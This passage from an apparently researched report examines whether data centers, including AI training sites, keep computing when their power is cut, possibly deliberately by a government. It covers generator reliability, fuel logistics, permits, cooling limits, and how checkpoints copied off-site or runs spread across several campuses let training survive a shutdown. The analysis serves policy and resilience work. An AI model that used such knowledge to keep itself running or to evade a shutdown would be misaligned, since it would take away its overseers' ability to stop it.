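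The 0.0025 rate is a poor basis for that conclusion. It comes from *A Benchmark on Reliability of Complex Discrete Systems* (Bouissou, 2017), which describes a test problem for reliability software, modeled on the emergency power supply of a French nuclear plant. Bouissou, who works for the French electricity company EDF, calls the failure data "fake" because the real data are confidential, though the orders of magnitude are realistic. The table repeats the calculation with measured rates from Marqusee and Stringer.

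| Assumption | Failures per running hour | At least 10 of 11 last 16 hours | At least 10 of 11 last 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear benchmark (Bouissou) | 0.0025 | 93% | 64% |
| US nuclear plants, measured | 0.0016 | 97% | 81% |
| Well-maintained generators | 0.0009 | 99% | 92% |
| Well-maintained, also counting failed starts and maintenance | 0.0009 | 96% | 88% |
| Poorly maintained generators | 0.016 | 24% | Under 1% |

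The fourth row is the most realistic for a large commercial site at full load. It implies a 4 percent chance of being short of power within 16 hours and a 12 percent chance within 48 hours. About 1 percentage point of each figure comes from sites that are short of power from the start because two or more generators are under repair or don't start.

The actual load also makes a large difference. At 75 percent of its design load, the site needs only eight generators. The chance that at least eight of the eleven last 48 hours is 99.8 percent with the fourth row's figures, and 97 percent even with the benchmark rate. These percentages apply only if any generator can feed any part of the building, which isn't true of every design. The 2020 NREL report found that a military base that linked its generators together, with one to spare, had a high chance of meeting its full critical load for two weeks.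 The generators were sized for the annual peak, and demand was usually lower. A data center's demand is probably steadier than a base's, so it would gain less from sizing for the peak.

Even with fewer than ten working generators, staff may be able to keep part of the site running by shedding some of the load, as Equinix did in Manhattan after Hurricane Sandy. But the remaining generators could overload and trip before anyone reacts.

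Assuming no repairs is cautious. Generators in the Army database took about 37 hours to repair on average, including the wait for parts. Marqusee and Stringer recommend assuming that a failed generator stays broken until the grid returns, because parts and technicians are hard to find in a long regional blackout. In Bouissou's benchmark, four-fifths of the failures are short ones that take ten hours to fix on average. If staff could fix those immediately, the 48-hour figure would rise from 64 to 97 percent. If only one building lost power, technicians could get there as usual, unless whoever cut the power also kept them out.

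### When one fault stops every generator

All of these calculations assume that generators fail independently. But generators share fuel, weather, control systems and often a manufacturer, so one cause can stop several at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

AWS (2012) describes in detail a generator failure at one of its Northern Virginia data centers on 29 June 2012. During a thunderstorm, a voltage spike at 7:24 p.m. Pacific time made two data centers switch to generators. One switched successfully. At the other, all the generators started but none could hold a stable voltage, so they never took the load. The UPS powered the servers until grid power returned shortly afterward and staff switched the site back to it.

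At 7:57 p.m. the grid failed again, and so did the transfer to generators. Servers began losing power at 8:04, as the UPS ran down. Staff stabilized the generators ten minutes later, and every rack had power by 8:24. Most of the virtual machines took until around midnight to come back, partly because a bottleneck slowed the server restarts.

AWS's generators were less than two years old and all the same brand. They had passed about eight hours of load tests at installation, and AWS tested them weekly. Seven weeks before the storm, the entire site had run on them successfully. Once staff got them working that night, they ran for more than 30 hours without trouble. AWS said it would repair or replace the equipment. In the meantime, it planned to give the generators more time to stabilize, widen the range of power quality that the switchgear would accept, and add staff who could switch to generator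 power by hand before the batteries ran out.

If generators failed independently, this event would have been almost impossible. With a 1 percent chance of each generator failing to start, the chance of all five failing would be one in ten billion. Adding more generators of the same type behind the same switchgear would probably not have helped.

Control faults have disrupted backup power at other sites too. In August 2011, lightning caused an explosion that disturbed the system for synchronizing the generators at an AWS site in Dublin and disabled some of them, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Outages Hit Microsoft, Amazon Cloud Datacenters After Lightning Strikes* (2011). A transformer failed at one of Microsoft's data centers in the western US on 7 February 2026, the date given in a copy of the company's *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2026). The generators started, but a control system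 fault blocked the transfer to generator power. The batteries lasted about 6 minutes and then the site lost all power, according to Microsoft's *Azure status history*.

In these cases computation stopped when the batteries ran out, after about 7 minutes at AWS in 2012, 6 at Microsoft in 2026 and 7 at Google's London facility. All three outages were temporary. AWS had its generators working within 20 minutes of the second grid failure. Google restored power after 80 minutes, but it used a grid connection, which a deliberate cut would have removed.

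Another Microsoft failure, in late May 2026, was closer to what a deliberate power cut would cause. Thunderstorms cut off all grid power to several buildings in the West US 2 region at once. Some generators couldn't synchronize under the sudden full load, and others overheated and shut down after the cooling systems failed. Microsoft wrote that this "exceeded our designed N+1 redundancy", according to *Azure incident*, a copy of its status updates on the outage tracker Pingoru. Microsoft was still investigating when it posted this and didn't say how many servers lost power. *Azure Multi-Service Degradation in West US 2 Region* (2026), a status page from Responsive, a Microsoft customer, listed the problem as resolved on the evening of 31 May.

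Fuel problems and bad weather can also affect every generator on a site at once. One bad delivery can contaminate all the tanks, and a flooded basement can cut off several engines, as in Manhattan. Cold can gel the diesel and weaken the starter batteries across a whole site, as it did in Texas. Dead batteries are a leading cause of generator failure, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Five more reasons generators fail when you need them the most*. Treated fuel and heated equipment prevent much of this, but only if the operator has paid for them in advance.

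Bouissou's benchmark assumes a 0.02 percent chance that a shared cause keeps both diesels in a pair from starting, and a 0.005 percent chance per hour that such a cause stops both while they run. Over 48 hours, that comes to about 0.26 percent. This is far below the 12 percent chance of independent failures at full load, but about the same as the 0.2 percent chance at 75 percent load. Once a site has enough spare capacity, shared causes are probably the main risk. The benchmark's numbers are invented, though, and the operators' incident reports don't include how many transfers succeeded, so nobody can calculate a real rate from them.

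### Batteries and switches cause more outages than generators

*Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports that half of the data center operators in Uptime Institute's 2025 annual survey had had an outage with some impact in the previous three years, down from 74 percent in 2020. About one in ten of those outages was serious or severe. Power problems caused 45 percent of the operators' most recent significant outages, compared with 54 percent a year earlier. Only 96 operators answered that question in 2025, so the drop could easily be chance.

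A separate Uptime Institute survey in early 2026 let its 129 respondents name up to three causes of major power outages over the past three years. UPS failures were the most common answer, at 39 percent, followed by transfer switches and then generators. This fits the incidents at AWS and Microsoft, where the engines started but the equipment between them and the servers didn't accept their power.

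The surveys count outages but leave out grid failures that sites got through, so they can't show how likely backup power is to fail in a given blackout. They also include faults unrelated to the grid, such as a UPS that breaks while grid power is normal.

Failure rates may be rising at new sites. Generators, switchgear and UPS units are in short supply, and some owners have bought used equipment or turned to suppliers with no record in data centers. Donnellan and colleagues believe this has contributed to several failures. The NREL data cover only generators that were already running before the shortage began, so they can't be used to measure its effect.

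## Can fuel deliveries keep generators running for days or weeks?

Fuel deliveries can keep a small data center running for weeks. A site drawing 5 megawatts burns about six tanker loads of diesel a week, which one supplier with one truck can deliver. A 1-gigawatt site would burn about 170 loads a day, more than 20 times what Foster Fuels delivered to all its customers in Texas during Uri. For sites in between, whether deliveries can keep up depends on the roads, the fuel terminals and how many other customers want diesel at the same time.

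### How resupply works

Large operators usually sign fuel contracts in advance. A contract sets how soon a truck must arrive after a call, such as the 24 hours that Foster promised Digital Realty, and can also give the operator priority. In 2022, when Europe feared winter blackouts after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Digital Realty bought extra diesel and negotiated priority delivery with its European suppliers, according to The Irish Times (2022). Most of its data centers there count as sites of national importance. A data center without that status may have to wait behind hospitals and emergency services, as many did after Hurricane Sandy.

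Operators don't always keep their tanks full. Equinix normally filled the tanks at its European sites to 60 percent, and in 2022 it raised the level to 90 percent at many of them. A tank that holds 48 hours of diesel when full holds about 29 hours at 60 percent and 43 at 90. An Equinix executive said the company was prepared to run for up to a week, according to Bisnow's *6 Months Later, Ukraine Conflict Continues To Impact Data Centers*, but it isn't clear whether that assumed fuel deliveries.

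Delivery trucks load at fuel terminals, where electric pumps move the diesel out of storage. Some Texas depots couldn't fill trucks during Uri because their pumps had no power, and filling stations in Spain had the same problem in the Iberian blackout. A power cut limited to one data center would leave the terminals running.

Diesel can also go bad in the tank. A site that runs its generators for three hours a year would take 16 years to use up a 48-hour supply, so most of the fuel is old unless staff replace it. Biodiesel, which is made from vegetable oil or animal fat and which some states require in the blend, keeps especially badly. *The Hidden 35 GW* (kilovar1959, 2026), a newsletter post about backup generators, explains that biodiesel absorbs moisture, microbes grow where the water settles at the bottom of the tank, and the fuel degrades within six months to a year. A sample from the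 top can look clean. The sludge reaches the engine only once the fuel level has dropped far enough, so it would probably cause trouble during a long run but go unnoticed in a monthly test. The post is by a pseudonymous writer and has no failure counts, so it's hard to know how common this is.

Cold can stop the flow of fuel much faster. During a snowstorm in January 2026, fuel in a line at a North Carolina data center run by Ensono, an IT services company, was close to gelling. Technicians got the fuel moving by restarting the generator, according to Hurley, a reporter for the trade publication IT Brew. Three to five technicians were sleeping at the site and checking the equipment every hour, and an unstaffed site might not have caught the problem in time.

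### Tanker loads by size of site

At 70 gallons per megawatt-hour, a rounded version of the burn rate used earlier, the daily need is:

gallons a day = actual load (megawatts) × 24 hours × 70

The table assumes tankers that hold 10,000 gallons.

| Actual load | Gallons a day | Tanker loads a day | Time between tankers | Fuel for 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 MW | 8,400 | 0.84 | 29 hours | 16,800 gallons |
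| 50 MW | 84,000 | 8.4 | Just under 3 hours | 168,000 gallons |
| 1 GW | 1,680,000 | 168 | 8 to 9 minutes | 3.4 million gallons |

At 5 megawatts, a site that starts with 48 hours of fuel can miss a delivery and keep running.

Supplying a 50-megawatt site takes more organization. Two tankers working around the clock can keep up if each round trip to the terminal takes four hours, including loading and unloading. But if ice closes the road for a day, the site falls eight loads behind.

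On the same assumption, a 1-gigawatt site would need 28 tankers in constant use, with about seven at the site at any moment if each took an hour to unload. A fleet that size is possible on good roads with a terminal nearby. But if the round trip took two days, as it might have for the trucks that came to Texas from distant states during Uri, the site would need 336 tankers.

Foster delivered about 500,000 gallons of diesel in Texas in roughly a week, the best available measure of what a supplier can do in an emergency. Spread evenly over that week, the fuel would supply about 42 megawatts. A 1-gigawatt site would burn it in about seven hours.

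Trucking limits fuel deliveries more than the supply of diesel does. The United States uses roughly 160 million gallons of diesel and heating oil a day, so a 1-gigawatt site running on generators would add about 1 percent to national demand. It would add a much larger percentage to local demand, and a region's terminals can load only a limited number of trucks a day.

Keeping generators fueled would be harder in a long blackout in Northern Virginia. Data centers there hold permits for more than 4,000 diesel generators totaling over 11 gigawatts, according to a count by the Loudoun Climate Project cited in Broadband Breakfast's *Dateline Ashburn*. That total includes spares, so the 3,800 megawatts that left the grid in July 2026 is a better guide to the load. Running that much on diesel would take about 640 tankers a day, or one every two and a quarter minutes.

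Nobody has tested whether the area could supply that much. Bisnow's *Why Using Diesel Generators At Virginia Data Centers Poses 'A Real Risk'* reported in 2023 that experts had serious doubts about the area's fuel storage. Anke Byer of CPP Wind Engineering Consultants expected fuel trucks to back up at the entrances to data center campuses.

Resupply becomes less practical as a site grows, but there is no fixed cutoff. With open roads and a contract in place, a site of up to about 50 megawatts could probably run on deliveries for weeks. Somewhere above 100 or 200 megawatts, the operator would need to have arranged a fleet of fuel trucks in advance. A 1-gigawatt site that hadn't done so would have little more than its stored fuel, and even a prepared one might fail in a regional emergency. These thresholds are estimates based on arithmetic, since no operator of that size has reported trying.

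A large site would be much easier to resupply if staff cut its load. If they cut a 1-gigawatt site to 50 megawatts, eight or nine fuel trucks a day could keep it running for as long as the generators kept working. Fifty megawatts is about five times what the computing equipment at MareNostrum 5 draws, so the site could still do a lot of computing.

### Long runs in Virginia and Ukraine

Fuel deliveries can keep generators running for weeks. Two of the longest runs on record were 42 days at HUB787 in Puerto Rico and three weeks at ESpanix's building in Madrid. Neither operator published its load.

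In the summer of 2025, a substation fire forced data centers in Loudoun County, Virginia, onto their generators. Mike Turner, a county supervisor, said the generators had to run for four or five days, according to Inside Climate News' *Virginia Regulators Weigh Expanded Use of Data Center's Polluting Generators*. He didn't say how many sites ran on them or how much power those sites used. In July 2026, a data center in nearby Sterling, run by the colocation company Vantage, spent almost 24 hours on generators after a power failure, Northern Virginia Magazine reported.

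Data centers in Virginia rarely run on generators for days or weeks. The state legislature's research staff found that most operators had no more than two minor outages per site in the previous two years, nearly all lasting one to five hours.

Long runs can also overheat a site. Brad Cochran, also of CPP, told Bisnow that a diesel generator's exhaust is typically around 900°F (480°C) and the air from its radiator close to 300°F (150°C). If the wind blows along a row of 50 or 60 generators, those at the far end take in the others' hot air and may lose power or shut down. The heat can also disable the chillers on the roof, most likely on a hot day when they are already near their limit. Cochran said designers' models of this were usually too simple because nobody expected the generators to run for long. CPP has an interest in the warning because it sells such studies, but hot exhaust did stop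 a generator at one site during Sandy.

Ukraine has had the longest test of backup power anywhere, because Russian missile strikes have repeatedly damaged its grid since 2022. The most direct of the few first-hand accounts from data centers there is a customer notice from Datagroup, a telecom company with two data centers in Kyiv. Datagroup said it was using its diesel generator every day to keep the sites running through long emergency power cuts, and would add the cost to customers' bills from December 2022. It had a reason to stress the expense, since it was explaining a price rise, and it gave no figures for daily hours or fuel. The notice is good evidence that the generator ran every day, but not that it ran continuously, since the grid may have come back between cuts.

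The Parkovy data center, also in Ukraine, was designed to run for 24 hours on 40,000 liters (about 10,600 gallons) of diesel, according to an older article in Data Center Dynamics. That is enough for a load of about 6 megawatts, and replacing it would take roughly one large tanker a day.

Data centers also had to compete for diesel with the owners of many new generators. By one report, some 300,000 generators reached Ukraine in December 2022 alone, most of them household-sized. Modern Power Systems (2023) noted that the country now had to distribute fuel to all of them.

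The best-documented failure at a Ukrainian data center during the war was unrelated to fuel. On 26 April 2025, De Novo, a cloud provider in Kyiv, lost power for 14 minutes, which took down services including the government's mobile app, Diia. According to The Kyiv Independent, an automatic power switch malfunctioned during maintenance and cut the site off from both its batteries and its diesel generators. De Novo (2025) reported that staff were in the final stage of replacing the UPS units and their batteries, and that the work should not have interrupted service because the site was built to Tier III.

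### The US emergency orders of 2026

In January 2026, as Winter Storm Fern approached, US Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked grid operators to be ready to use data centers' generators as a reserve for the grid. On 26 January the Department of Energy issued orders covering PJM and Duke Energy, a utility in the Carolinas, and ERCOT received similar authority. The Center for Progressive Reform (2026), a policy research group, wrote that the department had never issued such an order before that year.

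The orders rest on section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the secretary require the generation or delivery of electricity in an emergency. They only authorized a grid operator to direct the generators to run as a last resort, just before or during a level 3 Energy Emergency Alert, the stage at which the operator disconnects customers. Hospitals, emergency call centers, water plants and similar sites were exempt.

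PJM's *Notice Regarding Behind the Meter Emergency Procedure* (2026) explains how such a direction would reach a data center. PJM first has to use up its available power plants and its programs that pay customers to cut demand. It then tells the companies that own the transmission lines, which work with local utilities to contact each data center, normally through its account representative. This is a slow way to reach hundreds of buildings, and PJM warned data centers that the last stages of an emergency can come quickly.

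| Order in 2026 | Area | Did the grid operator direct data centers to run generators? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 January to 2 February | PJM | No | Bisnow |
| Late January | ERCOT | No | Bisnow |
| Late January | Duke Energy | Not stated | Department of Energy |
| February | Florida | Backup generators ran, but it isn't clear whose | American Public Power Association |
| 18 to 20 May | PJM | No | Hoplamazian |
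| 30 June to 7 July | PJM | No, but PJM told them to be ready within 15 minutes | Hoplamazian |
| 14 to 21 July | PJM | No | Hoplamazian |
| Late July | Southwest Power Pool | No | Hoplamazian |

The Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026) gives the dates of the January order, and the American Public Power Association (2026), which represents publicly owned utilities, mentions Florida. For the summer, Hoplamazian's *Power grids can't handle AI boom as summer heat triggers emergency orders* (2026) reported in late July that neither PJM nor Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid from Montana to Louisiana, had used its authority.

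Conditions during the evening peak on 2 July "nearly compelled" PJM to call on the generators, according to the Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026). Some news reports that week overstated what happened. Nilsen (2026), in *Energy Dept. directs data centers to use backup generators during heat wave*, wrote that Wright had directed data centers to use their backup supplies, but PJM never told them to.

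Some data centers did run generators in the heat for other reasons. On 3 July, when Ashburn reached 102°F (39°C), witnesses filmed dark smoke over a Digital Realty building there. The company said it had started its generators under one of PJM's programs to reduce peak demand, according to Business Insider's *Dark smoke rose above a Virginia data center* (2026). Data centers are only about 5 percent of the customers enrolled in those programs.

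The orders add almost no evidence of how long generators can keep running, because nobody has published how many sites ran them during Fern or the summer heat, or for how long. PJM has to list the generators for the Department of Energy only if it directs any to run. Inside Climate News' *Data Centers in PJM Grid Can Rely Solely on Generators* reports that Virginia's environmental regulator didn't know how many generators had run during Fern, because operators don't have to report it.

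Wright's case for the orders relied on an estimate that the country has more than 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation. The department repeated the number in *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Period of Hot Weather* (2026) without explaining how it reached that figure, and Nilsen noted that the department didn't say how much of the capacity was in the mid-Atlantic. Some of it is probably not at data centers. The newsletter post on the 35 gigawatts lists hospitals, refrigerated warehouses, water plants and indoor cannabis farms among the likely owners.

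The relief to the grid would also be smaller than the generators' total capacity. As Luke and Harrison point out, these generators usually power their own sites and don't send electricity to the grid, so each site can relieve the grid only of what it was drawing, however many spare generators it has.

If all 35 gigawatts of generators could run at once, they would burn about 59 million gallons of diesel a day, more than a third of what the country normally uses.

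### Permits that limit running hours

Air pollution permits limit how much operators may run their generators, even when they have enough fuel. Most data centers in Virginia use Tier II generators, an emissions class unrelated to Uptime Institute's Tiers. About 8,000 of the state's roughly 9,000 generators are Tier II, according to an environmental group cited by Inside Climate News. They may run only in an emergency, which the state generally defines as a "sudden and reasonably unforeseeable" event such as a power failure, and permits limit their hours and emissions. Cleaner Tier IV generators may also run at other times, but they cost more.

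Many permits also cap a whole site's yearly nitrogen oxide emissions. Sierra Club's *Amazon's Secret Coal Plant in Northern Virginia* (2026) found that four out of five Virginia permits since 2023 set this cap between 94 and 100 tons, just under the level that requires public notice. Sierra Club campaigns against this pollution, but anyone can check the caps in the public permits.

A cap like that can limit a big site's generators to very few hours. Large Tier II engines typically emit about 6 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, 96 tons allows about 14,500 megawatt-hours, which a 50-megawatt site would use up in 12 days and a 500-megawatt site in 29 hours. Equipment that cleans the exhaust can cut these emissions by 90 percent or more, which would let the generators run at least ten times as long.

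Emissions caps would probably not stop a data center from running its generators in a real blackout, because Hoplamazian reports that emissions during emergencies don't count toward a site's limit. The Center for Progressive Reform says some states exempt backup generators from permits on the assumption that they will rarely run.

Governments have been loosening the limits further. In 2023, when Virginia expected a local shortage of grid capacity, its Department of Environmental Quality drafted and published an order to let data centers run generators despite the terms of their permits. In September 2025 the department proposed to count a planned utility outage as an emergency if the utility gave 14 days' notice or less. The data center industry supported the change. Environmental lawyers replied that an event can't be both planned and unforeseeable, and that changing the definition would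 require a full rulemaking.

The federal orders of 2026 temporarily overrode the limits. Wittenberg (2026), in *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators*, described the January orders as putting grid reliability ahead of air pollution rules. Under the July order, generators could run only when PJM directed them to, and operators still had to monitor and report emissions as far as feasible. Ordinary law applied again once the order expired.

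A government could also try to use these rules to keep a data center's generators off after cutting its power. Under Virginia's current definition, a sudden cut would presumably count as an emergency, so the operator could legally run on diesel until the regulator or a court decided otherwise. Section 202(c) lets the energy secretary require the generation and delivery of electricity, but it doesn't mention ordering generators to stop. The government would probably need a different legal power and officials at the site to enforce it, since an engine with fuel keeps running whether or not its permit allows it.

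## Do data centers built for AI have the same backup?

Some of the largest AI data centers have no generator or battery backup for their main chips, so those chips would stop almost at once if the grid failed. Others have full backup, and a few generate their own electricity. Evidence from past blackouts comes almost entirely from colocation and cloud sites, so it applies to only some of the buildings where companies train and run AI models.

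### AI halls without generators or a UPS

The clearest case is Microsoft's Fairwater campus near Atlanta, which houses graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. In Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), Scott Guthrie, who runs the company's cloud business, said reliable grid power let Microsoft "forgo traditional resiliency approaches for the GPU fleet", including on-site generation, UPS systems and a second power line to each rack.

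Microsoft chose the location of its Fairwater Atlanta data center for the grid supply. It says the site can have power 99.99 percent of the time for the price usually paid for 99.9 percent, which means about 53 minutes a year without power instead of nearly nine hours. The computing equipment can draw about 636 megawatts, and OpenAI probably trains models there, according to *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of large data centers.

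Microsoft's statement covers only the GPUs, so the data storage and network equipment may well have backup. The site has some energy storage, but Microsoft describes it only as a way to smooth swings in the chips' power use. The decision depended on the grid near Atlanta, so the sister site in Wisconsin may be different.

Neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that rent out GPUs, also build this way. *Building AI data centres at half the cost* (Loizeau, 2026), a paper for the consultancy Analysys Mason, reports that GPU clusters in countries with reliable grids often have no diesel generators sized for their full load. Neoclouds keep the UPS and generators for storage, networking and the systems that assign work to machines, where a failure could destroy data or disrupt the whole site. Loizeau names no site without diesel, so it isn't clear how common this is.

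Meta has built some of its AI halls as large tents to save time. In *Meta Superintelligence Leadership Compute Talent and Data* (July 2025), the outside research firm SemiAnalysis interpreted the design as having no backup generation and taking its power from Meta's nearby substations. Meta also has a ten-year deal for two 200-megawatt off-grid gas plants to power its tents in New Albany, Ohio, according to Cleanview's *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase*. Tents that run on those plants would therefore keep working through a grid failure, even without diesel generators. In August, a drone video showed turbines running at one plant but not at the other, according to Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer*.

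Large computing sites have run without backup generators before. The Texas Advanced Computing Center had none during Winter Storm Uri, and Spain's MareNostrum 5 may have had none for its main chips in 2025.

### AI sites with full backup

Microsoft has accepted almost no backup for its AI chips in Georgia, but it wants far more reliable power at a planned 2.67-gigawatt AI campus in West Texas. Malik (2026) reported in *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* that Microsoft requires 99.999 percent reliability there, or about five minutes of downtime a year. Chris James, whose company is developing the campus with Chevron, said the extra engineering had delayed the first power from 2027 to 2028.

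AI data centers still normally have generators. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026), a research review, describes standby generators and a UPS as part of the power path to AI chips. Many AI chips are also in ordinary cloud and colocation buildings, which have the equipment described in earlier sections.

Meta's planned Hyperion campus at Holly Ridge, Louisiana, may be another example. Meta has asked for about 1,800 megawatts from the grid, and Epoch AI assumes that three gas turbines totaling 2,262 megawatts will serve as the campus's backup. Meta hasn't confirmed this, and the first phase probably won't open until 2028.

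Nobody seems to have published a count of AI sites with full backup, so we can't assume that either Fairwater or West Texas is typical.

Even where AI sites have backup equipment, it may fail more often than the record suggests. GPUs in a training run work in step, so the whole site's power draw can jump or collapse within seconds. Mughees and colleagues note that it can fall from nearly full load to 20 or 25 percent when the chips pause to exchange data. Malik, who spoke to more than three dozen power specialists, reported that these swings had worn out some batteries within months or even weeks, and that engine cranks had broken and turbines had cracked. One person involved in financing AI data centers told Malik that some were running only about 80 percent of the time. That is a single anonymous estimate, but if it's right, those sites are down for more than 70 days a year.

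### Why training can do without backup

A power cut affects AI training and inference very differently. Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, over weeks or months. Inference runs the finished model to answer users.

A training run regularly saves a checkpoint, a file that holds the model's weights, the other numbers that the training method needs, and the run's place in the training data. After a power failure, the operator can resume from the last checkpoint. A delay of several hours costs money but does not break a commitment to a customer.

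Mughees and colleagues write that operators generally can't postpone inference requests, because users are waiting for answers and a delay would miss the operators' targets for speed and quality of service. *Resiliency Requirements for AI training Deployments* (O'Neil, 2025) summarizes an Uptime Institute roundtable in January 2025, where managers from ten organizations agreed that resilience matters more once a model is serving users. Inference is therefore more likely than training to run in buildings with full backup. Loizeau expects that owners will have to refit some low-cost sites as time-critical inference grows.

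An AI data center earns roughly $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, according to Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, an analysis by the research firm Cleanview. At that rate, 53 minutes a year without power would cost a 1-gigawatt site about $1 million in lost revenue. Restarting the work after each outage could multiply that loss several times, but the total would still be small next to the price of a gigawatt of generators and batteries.

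A company that sells a model's answers has more to lose. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) puts its revenue at up to $100 billion a year per gigawatt, or about $11 million an hour. These are analysts' estimates from a period of very high demand, but the gap is wide enough to explain why the two kinds of site might have different backup.

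Some roundtable participants doubted that training sites could do without backup. They pointed out that a company racing to finish a model may need a resilient building, and that a site that has to shut down for maintenance could lose weeks of work time. According to the summary, if a whole site goes down, "the model can be lost" and training would have to start over, but that is true only if the checkpoints are lost too. The participants came from finance, manufacturing, colocation and healthcare, and the largest AI developers have more practice with restarts.

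Many sites do both kinds of work. Microsoft says it designed Fairwater for several kinds of workload, including reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces what worked. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning run on about 10,500 GPUs, with roughly four to five GPUs doing inference for each one training the model. No customer was waiting for the results of that inference. A power cut would have lost the attempts in progress, and about 2 percent of attempts took longer than an hour.

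### What a power cut does to a training run

When GPUs lose power, everything in their memory disappears, including a training run's progress since the last checkpoint. The checkpoints are on disks, which keep their data without electricity. Losing power to part of a cluster can stop the whole run, because the machines work in step and each one waits for the others.

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) has the best public measurements of how much time training loses to a restart. Lablup, which makes software for managing GPU clusters, studied 55 days of operation on a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 chips that was being used to train Solar Open, a language model with 102 billion parameters.

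During the main phase of training, the cluster saved a checkpoint about every 2 hours and 13 minutes, and each save took about 18 seconds. For 23 runs that ended abnormally, Lablup compared the time of the failure with the time of the last save. Each failure lost an average of 59 minutes of work, close to half the interval between saves, as one would expect if failures happen at random moments. Loading the checkpoint and training data took another 33 minutes on average.

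If the power failed for an hour at a site like this, the run would fall behind by about two and a half hours:

- 59 minutes of lost work to repeat
- 60 minutes without power
- 33 minutes to load the saved state

This assumes that the hardware starts normally and that someone restarts the run as soon as the power returns. Loizeau's suggestion that an outage may erase only seconds or minutes of computing looks too optimistic for a cluster that saves its progress every two hours.

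Operators could lose less work by saving more often, but each save briefly interrupts the chips. A standard formula gives the interval that wastes the least time:

best interval = √(2 × time per save × average time between failures)

With 18 seconds per save and 56.2 hours between failures, the best interval between saves is about 45 minutes. Lablup calculated that the actual interval was about three times too long. In the last phase of training, the cluster saved every 81.5 minutes, which was only slightly less efficient than the best interval.

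Larger clusters have more failures unrelated to power. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. *Checkmate* (2025), a paper on faster ways to save training progress, calculates that with a save every 30 minutes, each failure in that run would waste 4,096 GPU-hours on average, or 15 minutes of work across all the chips. A developer at this scale already needs a routine for restarting after such failures, and a power cut is one more interruption to handle.

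Before a large cluster can resume training, its GPUs also have to set up their communication groups again, which can take up to 1,000 seconds with 2,048 GPUs, according to *FFTrainer* (2025). Reflection AI's report on its Beam model, trained on 6,144 GPUs, describes several power events that made the whole cluster unusable. Loading the saved state took only 11.8 percent of the restart time.

If a model is saved only on disks in the building, a lasting power cut makes it unusable until the power returns or someone moves the disks. But developers often keep copies elsewhere. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that the K2-Horizon models were saved about every 250 training steps, and that a scheduled job copied finished checkpoints to Amazon's cloud storage. Anyone with those copies and enough chips could resume the run at another site.

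Cutting the power to a single campus might not stop a training run. Loizeau reports that developers increasingly spread one run over several data centers, and that such a run can continue more slowly if one site goes down. Microsoft has linked its Fairwater sites with dedicated fiber so that one run can span them.

### How soon cooling stops the chips

Cooling can limit how long computation continues at sites where batteries and generators keep the chips running but the cooling pumps have stopped. In a hall with no backup for its GPUs, cooling isn't a separate limit, because the chips stop producing heat when the power fails.

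A rack at Fairwater draws about 140 kilowatts, and water flowing over the chips carries the heat away. Conventional racks draw 5 to 20 kilowatts, according to Loizeau. Nvidia's newest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, draws 190 to 230 kilowatts, according to Mughees and colleagues.

By a rough calculation, that leaves less than a minute. If the rack and its pipes hold 50 liters of water, heating that water by 30°C takes about 6,300 kilojoules, which a 140-kilowatt rack produces in 45 seconds and a 230-kilowatt rack in 27 seconds. The 50 liters is a guess. The real time could be longer because the metal would absorb some heat too, or shorter because once the water stops moving, only the part touching the chips absorbs much heat. Chips that get too hot slow down and then switch off to protect themselves.

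At Google's site in the Netherlands, the first storage clusters shut down 68 minutes after the chilled-water pumps stopped. A dense AI rack would shut down before anyone could find the fault, and possibly before the pumps had restarted on generator power. Operators who want to keep the chips running during the switch to generators therefore have to put the pumps on the UPS as well.

If the pumps keep running but the chillers or outdoor fans have stopped, the water in the wider cooling system absorbs the heat for a while. The Texas Advanced Computing Center's million gallons of water would warm by 10°C in about seven hours at the center's usual load of 6 megawatts. At Fairwater Atlanta's 636 megawatts, the same amount of water would warm that much in about four minutes. The sites' actual reserves may be larger, but a huge AI campus can't rely on stored cold water for long.

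In a power cut lasting days, data centers that cool by evaporation also need a water supply, using about 1.5 liters for each kilowatt-hour of heat. A 100-megawatt site that relied entirely on evaporation would need roughly 940,000 gallons of water a day, more than five times the volume of diesel its generators would burn. If a regional blackout also stopped the public water pumps, the site could overheat with plenty of fuel left, unless it had its own well or a very large tank.

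Newer AI sites depend much less on water. Fairwater's cooling system recirculates its water, and Microsoft says the first fill is about what 20 homes use in a year and should last at least six years. Over 90 percent of the facility uses dry cooling, in which fans blow air over pipes, according to notes on the design by Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist. The rest uses outside air and evaporation. Loizeau says more sites can now use dry cooling because AI chips can run with coolant at about 40°C, and outdoor air is nearly always cool enough to bring the water back to that temperature. The fans and pumps still need electricity.

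### Sites that generate their own power

Getting a large grid connection can take years, so some AI developers have built their own power plants. The industry calls these plants "behind the meter" because they are on the customer's side of the electricity meter. They mostly burn natural gas from a pipeline, so they don't depend on diesel deliveries.

Whether such a site keeps running when the grid fails depends on how much power it generates and how much it imports. Holbrook and colleagues describe several arrangements for a 1,000-megawatt data center. The last column of the table is derived from their numbers, on the assumption that the plant keeps running when the grid connection is suddenly lost.

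| Arrangement | Own generation | Most it can import | If the grid fails at full load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly grid power | 250 MW | 1,000 MW | 750 MW must stop or switch to backup |
| Mostly own power, full connection | 1,200 MW | 1,000 MW | Keeps running |
| Mostly own power, small connection | 1,200 MW | 250 MW | Keeps running |
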